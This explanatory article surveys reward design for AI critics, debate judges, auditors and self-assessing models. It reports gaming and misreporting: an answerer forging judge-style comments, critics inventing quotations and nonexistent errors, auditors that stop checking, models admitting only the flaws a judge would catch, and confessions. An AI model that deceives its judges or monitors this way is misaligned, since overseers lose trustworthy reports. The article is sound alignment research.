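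Tang and colleagues had used a similar order a few months earlier. Their critic first earned 1 for a correct verdict. Later, each time it correctly flagged a wrong answer, it also earned the share of eight revisions that were right. A correct flag could then earn more than a correct approval, and with *q* at 0.2 the threshold would be 1/2.2, or about 0.45. When training continued with this added reward, the model solved 21.2% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition after revision, compared with 19.6% when it continued with the verdict reward alone. Adding the revision reward from the start also raised the figure, from 18.5% to 19.5% after a single stage. These comparisons don't show how much the order matters.

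Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, rewarded critics only for their final verdicts because the steps of a critique are hard to verify. They found this reward noisy, which is also a reason not to rely on it alone.

Some designers combine the two rewards without separate stages. In *ProCrit*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for a model that detects sarcasm in posts with images. The critic scores the model's reasoning 0, 1 or 2. It gains a point for giving 2 to a right answer or 0 to a wrong one, and loses a point for the reverse. It also gains a point if its feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer, and loses one if the feedback makes a right answer wrong. For a choice between the top and bottom scores, the threshold would be (2 + *h*) / (4 + *q* + *h*), or 0.52 with the same values of *q* and *h*.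 The revision reward barely changes the threshold because the verdict reward is much larger.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Two later papers bear on Xi and colleagues' results, but neither confirms the split between cautious and aggressive critics. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the model that receives the criticism. The model answered a science question, received a stock comment, and then answered again. The comment challenged the answer, asked for a check or agreed with the answer. The reward was 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1.0 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and −0.1 for staying wrong. The table shows averages over three sets of questions for a 9-billion-parameter model, as the researchers added parts of their method one at a time.

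| Training | Questions repaired | Questions spoiled | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward by type of change | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| With adjusted weights for each type | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |

Here the model chooses between keeping and changing its answer, and changing a right answer almost always makes it wrong. In the threshold formula, *h* is therefore close to 1, so a reward for the final answer should favour caution. Instead, the model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones about 40% more often, though each increase was only about one question in a hundred. These results show no sign of the caution that Xi and colleagues saw with the equivalent reward.

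The adjusted weights fit the calculation better. The model earns 1.6 more for keeping a right answer than for spoiling it, and 1.1 more if it repairs a wrong answer than if the answer stays wrong. If a changed wrong answer has a 50% chance of becoming right, the threshold for changing an answer is 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the final-answer reward. The model did spoil fewer answers with these weights. When the researchers raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4, the model spoiled more answers, as the formula predicts, but it also repaired fewer, which the formula doesn't explain.

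These weights have a possible loophole, since a model is rewarded more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. Xu and colleagues direct the training mainly at the second answer, and the 9-billion-parameter model's first answers did not get worse.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested staged rewards on web pages. A single model wrote a page, judged whether it met each requirement, suggested repairs and then revised the page. Browser tests supplied the correct verdicts. The verdict reward gave equal weight to met and unmet requirements, and the helpfulness reward was the average improvement over three revisions. The staged version used the verdict reward alone for 15 updates, then the helpfulness reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward. The table gives the scores of the first drafts and the revised pages on two benchmarks.

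| Critic's reward | WebRise, draft → revised | WebGen-Bench, draft → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Staged | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

The staged reward led to the best revised pages on both benchmarks. But the same model wrote the drafts, and these were also best under the staged reward. Drafts improved most in revision with the helpfulness reward alone, by 3.7 and 11.9 points, compared with 2.4 and 4.7 with the staged reward. Much of the staged reward's lead therefore came from better drafts. The larger improvement doesn't show that the helpfulness reward produced better critiques, because better drafts may be harder to improve.

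Meng and colleagues don't report how often each critic flagged met and unmet requirements, so their results support staged training but don't show whether the rewards bias critics in opposite directions. They also adapted Critique-RL to web pages, training the critic but not the writer. This raised the WebRise score from 32.8 to 33.8 but lowered the WebGen-Bench score from 31.1 to 28.5, compared with the same cycle of drafting, criticism and revision without any training.

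## Debate critics rewarded when the judge rejects an answer

The rewards described so far depend on a correct label, a test result or another model's opinion of the critique. In debate, the critic's reward depends on whether it persuades a judge. One model answers a question, a critic replies, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. Accepting it raises the answerer's reward and lowers the critic's by the same amount, so the critic does best to argue against every answer, including the correct ones. Researchers who train models this way tolerate that because they intend to keep only the answerer.

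### How debate is supposed to find the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a human judge to answer alone. In the proposed debate, two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. The models get a reward only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

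In one of their examples, a model states how many primes there are below a trillion, and the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. The model must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The model then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 steps the dispute has narrowed to one number, which the judge can check. If the original total was right, the opponent cannot win.

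The judge sees only a tiny part of the calculation, but the opponent picked that part because it contained the error. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players and enough turns, an efficient judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe many of these problems have solutions that such a judge could not check directly. A debate with only one reply is less powerful. The answerer then wins only if it can find an answer that the judge will accept whatever the critic says.

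Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it recognized 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Its remaining errors were more systematic than before, because the program arguing for wrong digits had learned to exploit the judge's particular weaknesses. Most of the false claims that the judge accepted were that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8.

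### Why the critic might not need to be honest

In the original proposal, the players choose what to argue and may agree with each other. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage because no player is rewarded for fooling the judge. The one-sided critic loses that advantage because it gets the same reward for fooling the judge about a correct answer as for exposing a wrong one.

A team at Google DeepMind defends the one-sided version in a blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are, and on this view only the judge's verdict has to be neutral. The team would consider the debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied, because they only care whether the answerer's first response is right.

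*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes this idea. If *P* is the chance that the judge accepts, one player earns *P* and the other earns 1 − *P*. When a judging procedure with the right properties exists, the player who argues for the correct answer earns more on average, whatever the opponent says.

A simple calculation, which is not in these papers, shows what the argument requires of the judge. The figures are invented.

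| | No critic | Critic that always objects | Critic that overwhelms the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 75% | 5% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Answerer's extra reward for being right | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the middle column, the critic objects to everything and the judge rejects 25% of the right answers, up from 10%. The answerer still has more to gain from being right than it had without a critic. If an objection made the judge reject right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, its effect would cancel out in training, like any fixed part of a reward. In the last column, the critic is so persuasive that right and wrong answers receive the same reward, so the answerer has no reason to be right.

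The argument therefore assumes that even as training makes the critic more persuasive, persuading the judge to reject a right answer remains harder than persuading it to reject a wrong one. Irving and colleagues worried that this might not hold for human judges, who tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges or giving more weight to the better ones.

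For the critic, the same reward removes any reason to approve. Suppose that objecting, instead of approving, raises the chance of rejection by *f* if the answer is faulty and by *g* if it is acceptable. If *p* is the probability of a fault, objecting adds

*pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*

to the critic's average reward. As long as objections sway the judge at all, this is positive for every *p*, so the flagging threshold is zero. Even a critic that is certain an answer is right does better to attack it.

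### A test with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, the DeepMind researchers tested one-sided debate on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on another model's verdicts. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, was both answerer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers kept frozen. It could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The answerer started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the judge was weaker than the answerer for most of the training.

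The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, then voted on whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times for each debate. The answerer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the answerer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the answerer directly for being right.

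| Source of the answerer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. The researchers attach more importance to the critic's effect after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the answerer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. This matters because debate is meant for tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

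Without a critic, the answerer learned to deceive the judge crudely, by adding comments to its solutions that were written to look as if they came from the judge or from a critic that had found no errors. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The answerer trained with a critic didn't learn to fake comments, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

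The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with correct answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted half of each batch to the critic, so slower learning may explain part of the delay before the judge became unreliable. It probably doesn't explain the whole delay. When the researchers played earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, both seemed to have mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training, and accuracy held up after that point.

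### What the reward did to the critic

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. We would expect this change if the critic's flagging threshold were zero.

Critics ended up behaving the same way whichever of two sets of instructions they were trained with. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and regard misleading the judge as a failure. They also tried telling it to give the strongest evidence against every solution and never suggest that one was correct.

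The reward also overrode instructions given to the answerer. When the researchers told it to produce convincing but wrong answers, it did so at first, and in one early solution it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an answerer with normal instructions. An instruction to behave well also lost its effect where it conflicted with the reward.

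Some of the trained critic's objections were useful. One solution found the minimum of an expression by assuming a value that the variables could never produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic wrongly objected to how a correct solution to a problem about geometric sequences had handled a term equal to zero. The judge went through the algebra and accepted the solution. The critic also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

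The judge's instructions warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. This may have helped the judge resist the critic, but the warning wasn't enough on its own. In preliminary experiments with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. According to the team's blog post, the answerer's accuracy then collapsed. This fits the last column of the earlier table of invented figures, where the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike.

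The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. The results were similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The researchers think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts it.

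They also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before it answered and by limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which left it barely able to solve the problems itself. The critic responded with bluffs that easily swayed the judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the question, and put its accusations in capital letters.

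Even so, debate with the weakened judge gave better results than training on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. Letting the answerer reply to the critique improved results further, and the answerer became nearly as accurate as in a debate with one critique and the normal judge. A reply had not helped with the normal judge. The replies were not much more honest than the critiques, since the answerer also began using capital letters and accusations, but the judge resumed checking the mathematics after reading both sides.

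In the most extreme version, the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that did not exist, and training did not discourage this because the judge believed the claims. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than in the same debates without these instructions, but the answerer's peak accuracy was about the same. So a dishonest critic did not prevent the answerer from improving, as long as right answers still won more often than wrong ones.

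*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which the answerer also became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. Its problems were easier, and the untrained model could already solve most of them.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it commits to anything. The DeepMind team considers this partly intended, since an answer has to be very convincing to survive such an opponent. But they also describe the critic's shouting and bluffing as one of the main drawbacks of their method. A critic that can bluff the judge into rejecting right answers may also distract it from the real flaw in a wrong one. Either way, this critic is unsuitable as a monitor outside the debate, because it has learned to object to nearly everything.

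### Other ways to reward a debate critic

The critic might have objected so often because it couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, the researchers trained it with two other rewards that used the correct answers, while a frozen model wrote the solutions.

Under one of these rewards, the critic acted as a judge and was rewarded when its verdict was correct. It learned to judge reasonably well, including on problems held out from training. The model could therefore recognize wrong solutions, but the debate reward had given it no incentive to report them.

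Under the other, the critic earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict. It had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones. In the notation used above, attacking is now better when *pf* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, which gives a threshold of

*g* / (*f* + *g*).

The threshold is one half if the judge is as easy to sway about right answers as about wrong ones. This reward differs from the debate reward only in the sign of the second term, so the critic now loses reward when it persuades the judge to reject a right answer.

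The critic improved under this reward, but slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or that the critic's objections had too little effect on them. In the second case, *f* and *g* are small. Suppose a correct objection raises the chance of rejection from 50% to 55%. The critic then earns only 0.05 more on average for making it, while chance alone typically moves the average of eight independent votes by about 0.18. The critic would need many debates to learn that the objection had helped. The researchers did not investigate which explanation was right, and they warn that the scores under the two rewards are not directly comparable.

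Computing either reward requires correct answers, which a designer could instead use to train the answerer directly. The rewards would be useful in practice if a critic trained on problems with known answers stayed honest on problems with unknown answers, but the experiment did not test this.

A fixed penalty for each objection could be applied without knowing the correct answers. It would be similar to making an auditor pay for its own audits. With a penalty of *k*, the critic would gain from objecting only when *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g* was greater than *k*. If *f* were 0.5, *g* 0.1 and *k* 0.2, the threshold for *p* would rise from zero to 0.25. But the penalty works only while *k* is between *g* and *f*. If the critic became persuasive enough to push *g* above 0.2, it would object every time again. None of the debate experiments described here tried such a penalty.

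In preliminary tests, the DeepMind researchers allowed the debate to end in a draw, or used a frozen critic instead of training one. Neither did better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic has to be trained together with the answerer. But in another experiment they cite, which imitated training by choosing the best of many sampled responses, critiques made the answerer more accurate while optimizing the critic added little. If a frozen critic is good enough, designers could get most of the benefit without teaching a model to bluff. The two results come from different models and methods, so it is still unclear whether the critic needs to be trained.

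Earlier researchers avoided a one-sided critic by assigning each debater an answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models debated questions about a text that had two possible answers, and had to defend the wrong one half the time. The models were still rewarded for persuasion rather than truth, but the reward no longer favored rejection, because each answer had an advocate. This was the first work to show that training models to debate makes the judge more accurate. Assigned sides suit questions with a fixed pair of answers but are less suited to training a model to find its own answer. They also force one debater to argue for something false, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

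A more recent proposal is prover–estimator debate, in which an estimator evaluates a prover's arguments. Its inventors designed it for arguments that are persuasive but too tangled for a judge to evaluate. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first complete version with language models and reinforcement learning, using questions about long texts. They report that it failed, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

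### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied what a critic contributes when it has not been rewarded for objecting. They did not train any models. A strong model answered a question, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and the two argued their positions before a weaker judge. The critic could support a right answer without penalty. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only from the answerer, an arrangement called consultancy.

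They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or on the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when they added a critic. The last two columns come from a simpler comparison without speeches, in which the judge saw the answer either alone or with the critic's opening comment.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
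|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges. They accepted wrong answers less often than under consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected right answers about as often. An answerer that argues for its own answer makes a judge more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right, but the critic gave the judge specific reasons to reject it, such as an input on which a program would fail. Elasky and colleagues consider a drop in wrongly accepted answers the more valuable kind of improvement when the verdicts are used to train another model.

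In the simpler comparison, the pattern was different for Opus 4.5, which alone tended to reject right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. The critic's comment mainly persuaded it to accept more of these right answers, though it also accepted slightly more wrong ones. A critic that is free to agree can thus correct a judge's bias in either direction. A critic that always objects could only have made Opus more reluctant to accept right answers.

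Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the three successful pairs, the judges did their own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. In these two pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so checking its claims would have helped the judge little.

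Since both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Another test supports the condition about the critic's ability. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge did no better than the old one with a critic, but much better without one. Simplifying the old judge's instructions had a similar effect, reducing the advantage to 7.3 points.

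In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and restated the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. Together with the replacement test, this implies that the judge should be strong enough to use the critic's arguments but not so strong that it doesn't need them.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second answerer arguing for its own solution did not help in the two pairs where the researchers tried it, so the improvement came from having an independent check rather than more text to read.

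These critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers rather than invented faults. The three successful judges ended up within 3 points of their critics' macro-F1, so a judge could have done nearly as well just by copying its critic's stance. Copying would work badly with the critic that DeepMind trained, which objects to nearly every answer. An objection from that critic is not in itself evidence that the answer is wrong, so the judge can learn something only by checking what the objection contains.

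Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on debate to label answers. If the critic is also being trained to win, one test at the start is not enough. Training changes how often the critic objects and how convincing its false claims are, so a judge that could accurately check an untrained critic's claims may fail to do so once the critic has been trained.

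## Checkers trained together with the model they check

When developers train a monitor together with the model it checks, the base rate of faults changes during training. A monitor that catches many faults trains the other model to make fewer, so if the monitor is rewarded for catches, its reward shrinks and it can lose its incentive to keep looking. If one model does both jobs, it may get more reward for approving its own work than for reporting faults in it.

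### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues study joint training with a simple game. A solver gives an answer, and an auditor decides whether to flag it. A flag starts an audit, which in the simplest version always reveals whether the answer is good or faulty. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> if the answer is faulty and loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> if it is good. It also loses *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit, and it earns nothing for approving an answer.

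After the cost of the audit, a correct flag earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub> and a false alarm costs *r*<sub>fp</sub> + *r*<sub>audit</sub>. The formula for the flagging threshold then gives

(*r*<sub>fp</sub> + *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>).

If *r*<sub>catch</sub> is 1, *r*<sub>audit</sub> is 0.1 and *r*<sub>fp</sub> is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4.

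The solver earns *r*<sub>A</sub> if its answer is good or if nobody audits it, and a smaller amount, *r*<sub>M</sub>, if an audit finds a fault. A faulty answer also earns it an extra Ω, which stands for whatever makes faulty answers attractive in training, such as raters who prefer a plausible guess to an admission of uncertainty. If the auditor audits a share *q* of the answers, a faulty answer lowers the solver's reward by *q*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>) on average and raises it by Ω. The solver therefore earns more from good answers when *q* is above Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

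No fixed pair of behaviours is stable if Ω is smaller than the penalty gap *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> and a catch earns more reward than an audit takes away.

| Solver's answers | Auditor | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|
| All faulty | Never audits | The auditor, by auditing |
| All faulty | Always audits | The solver, by giving good answers |
| All good | Always audits | The auditor, by stopping |
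| All good | Never audits | The solver, by giving faulty answers |

Neither can gain by changing only if both mix their behaviour in the right proportions. The share of faulty answers must equal the auditor's threshold, and the share of audits must equal the solver's. This is called a mixed equilibrium, and in it

share of good answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>),

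share of answers audited = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

With the numbers above, 60% of the answers are good. The solver's rewards don't appear in that formula, so penalizing faulty answers more harshly doesn't make them rarer. The table shows this for Ω = 0.2 and a penalty gap that starts at 1.

| | Good answers | Answers audited | Faulty answers that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|
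| Original rewards | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Solver's penalty gap doubled | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch doubled | 76% | 20% | 19% |

Suppose the penalty gap doubles while the auditor is checking 20% of the answers. A faulty answer now loses the solver 0.4 reward on average and gains it only 0.2, so the solver learns to give more good ones. But once fewer than 40% of the answers are faulty, auditing lowers the auditor's reward on average, so it learns to audit less. When it audits fewer than 10% of the answers, faulty answers raise the solver's reward again. The harsher penalty has halved the audit rate and left more faults undetected.

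Agarwal and colleagues note that this is an old result about inspectors and offenders, called the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments they cite, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting what will happen. It also assumes that the auditor can't tell good answers from faulty ones before flagging them. A real auditor reads the answers, so it can keep flagging suspicious ones even when faults are rare.

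Rewarding the auditor more for catches works better in the table, but only up to a point if audits are sometimes wrong. Suppose 20% of answers fail the audit even when the solver is trying to be right, partly because of honest errors and partly because of errors in the audit. With the other two penalties unchanged, the auditor's average reward for auditing such an answer is 0.2*r*<sub>catch</sub> − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1. If the reward for a catch is above 2.5, this average is positive, and the auditor does best by flagging everything, however hard the solver tries.

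### Changing the rewards during training

The designer wants good answers with few audits, since audits use up resources. No fixed rewards make that state stable, because a solver that nobody audits gains from faulty answers. Training may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either, since two learning models can circle around it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards while the models learn. Because models change their behaviour gradually, a well-timed change in the rewards might keep the pair near a state it would otherwise leave.

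They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test that a faulty program should fail, or declined to flag anything. The researchers scored each outcome by how desirable it was:

- 1 for a correct program that the auditor didn't flag
- 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught
- 0.1 for declining to answer
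- −0.3 for a false alarm
- −1 for a wrong program that it missed

Before each of 80 rounds of training, a controller used these scores to pick one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favouring sets that had recently led to high scores but still trying the others. The scores themselves were not rewards. The solver and the auditor then trained separately, each with the other frozen.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all outputs on held-out problems |
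|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, the controller's default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Both models, adjusted rewards | 28.6% |

The adjusted rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs than the best alternative, the fixed default rewards. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the share of wrong programs was 56.75%, compared with 84.0% for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a 32% reduction.

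Most of this improvement came from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, 85% of its programs failed, about the same as for the untrained model. On the problems it would have declined, 99% of its forced answers failed, so it had learned which problems to avoid. That is useful, but the trained solver solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. It also did worse there than the untrained model by the researchers' own scoring of outcomes.

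Declining can't be the goal in itself, because a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did so on 97.5% of the held-out problems and on every LiveCodeBench problem. The pair trained with adjusted rewards did not end up declining almost everything.

### An auditor that stopped flagging

In the run with default rewards, the auditor was declining to flag 99.7% of the time when the researchers examined it partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as the problem from the game appearing in practice, with the rewards giving the auditor too little reason to keep checking as correct programs became more common.

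The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the auditor had trouble writing good tests. There were plenty of bugs to catch, since about 60% of this run's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong programs, although the solver may have done better on its training problems. A test that exposed a bug earned a reward of 1, and a malformed test earned −2. On a wrong program, a valid test that failed to expose a bug earned −0.15 and declining earned 0. On a correct program, a test that the program passed earned 0 and declining earned 0.05. An auditor that seldom found bugs therefore got more reward by declining, however many bugs there were. Standard GRPO would make this worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a difference of 0.05 produces a full-sized update when the other outputs in the group all earn the same.

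With fixed rewards of 0 or 1, by contrast, the auditor stayed active. It earned 1 if a correct program passed its test but nothing if it declined to write one, so it always had a reason to write tests.

Once the auditor stopped catching wrong programs under the default rewards, the solver had no incentive to decline problems. A correct program earned 1, and an uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as declining. If the auditor had caught half the wrong programs, declining would have earned more on average whenever the chance of success was below about 38%.

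It is less clear that the improvement came from choosing the rewards carefully. The controller used each of its eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. A controller that picked sets at random might have behaved similarly, but the main comparisons don't include one. Varying the rewards may itself have helped, for example by making the auditor active again whenever it became passive. Changing them too often seemed to do harm. In a separate comparison, 40 long rounds worked better than 80, and 160 short ones worked worse. All of these results come from single training runs.

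The researchers also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the adjusted run. Later solvers did better with almost any auditor, while the auditors stopped improving after about a quarter of the training. The auditor with the best average performance came from round 22 of 80.

### Models that assess their own work

An auditor in this game earns nothing when the solver does well. A model that assesses its own work may have a stake in the verdict, and the effect on the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose a checker earns 1 for a correct verdict and also receives a share σ of the reward that the work earns once the checker approves it, whether or not the work is good. If that reward is 1, σ is a flat payment for approving, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to

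(1 + σ) / 2.

With a share of 0.4, the checker should flag only when a fault is at least 70% likely, and with a full share it should never flag. The debate critic has the opposite incentive, since it is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer.

Shao and colleagues noticed this kind of leniency in the model that writes proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. It could still improve a proof after reading the judge's comments, so the weakness was in how it assessed its own work.

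They then trained the model to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, with a reward of

0.76 × judge's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × meta-verifier's rating,

or nothing if the output had the wrong format. The accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's own score and the judge's. The table shows what this pays if the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

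| Judge's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model earns 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and nothing for denying it. The judge scores the proof separately, so the admission doesn't reduce the model's reward for the proof. A correct proof still earns about four times as much as a failed one the model admits to, so the model also has a reason to fix the flaws it finds before it finishes.

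The relative size of the two weights also matters. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of proving it and can't tell whether it has succeeded. If it makes a real attempt and calls the result flawed, its average reward is 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.29, slightly more than the 0.24 it would get for writing an obviously bad proof and admitting it. With the weights reversed, the real attempt would average 0.71 and the deliberately bad proof would get 0.76. This calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the reward for honesty should be smaller than the reward for the work when both go to the same output.

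The model is rewarded for agreeing with the judge, which is not quite the same as being rewarded for honesty. Suppose the model recognizes a fatal flaw that the judge has only a 30% chance of noticing. Admitting the flaw earns an extra 0.07 on average (0.24 × 0.3), while calling the proof correct earns an extra 0.17. The model therefore has a reason to admit only the flaws that the judge would probably find anyway.

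After training, the model could improve a proof by revising it until the model gave it full marks or ran out of attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had the model make 32 separate tries at each. The proofs improved with more rounds of revision, and those the model rated highest were much better than average. When the model couldn't solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. These results don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward, and the team's own judge scored the proofs in the revision test.

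### Confessions with a reward of their own

A designer can also keep the two rewards entirely separate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model that writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The answer's reward does not depend on that score, and nothing the model admits can lower it.

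To see what the separation changes, suppose the model has cheated on a programming task and fooled the task's judge, which gives it a reward of 1. An honest confession has a 90% chance of satisfying the confession judge, and a false denial has a 50% chance.

| | Total after an honest confession | Total after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Admitting the cheat cancels the task reward | 0.9 | 1.5 |

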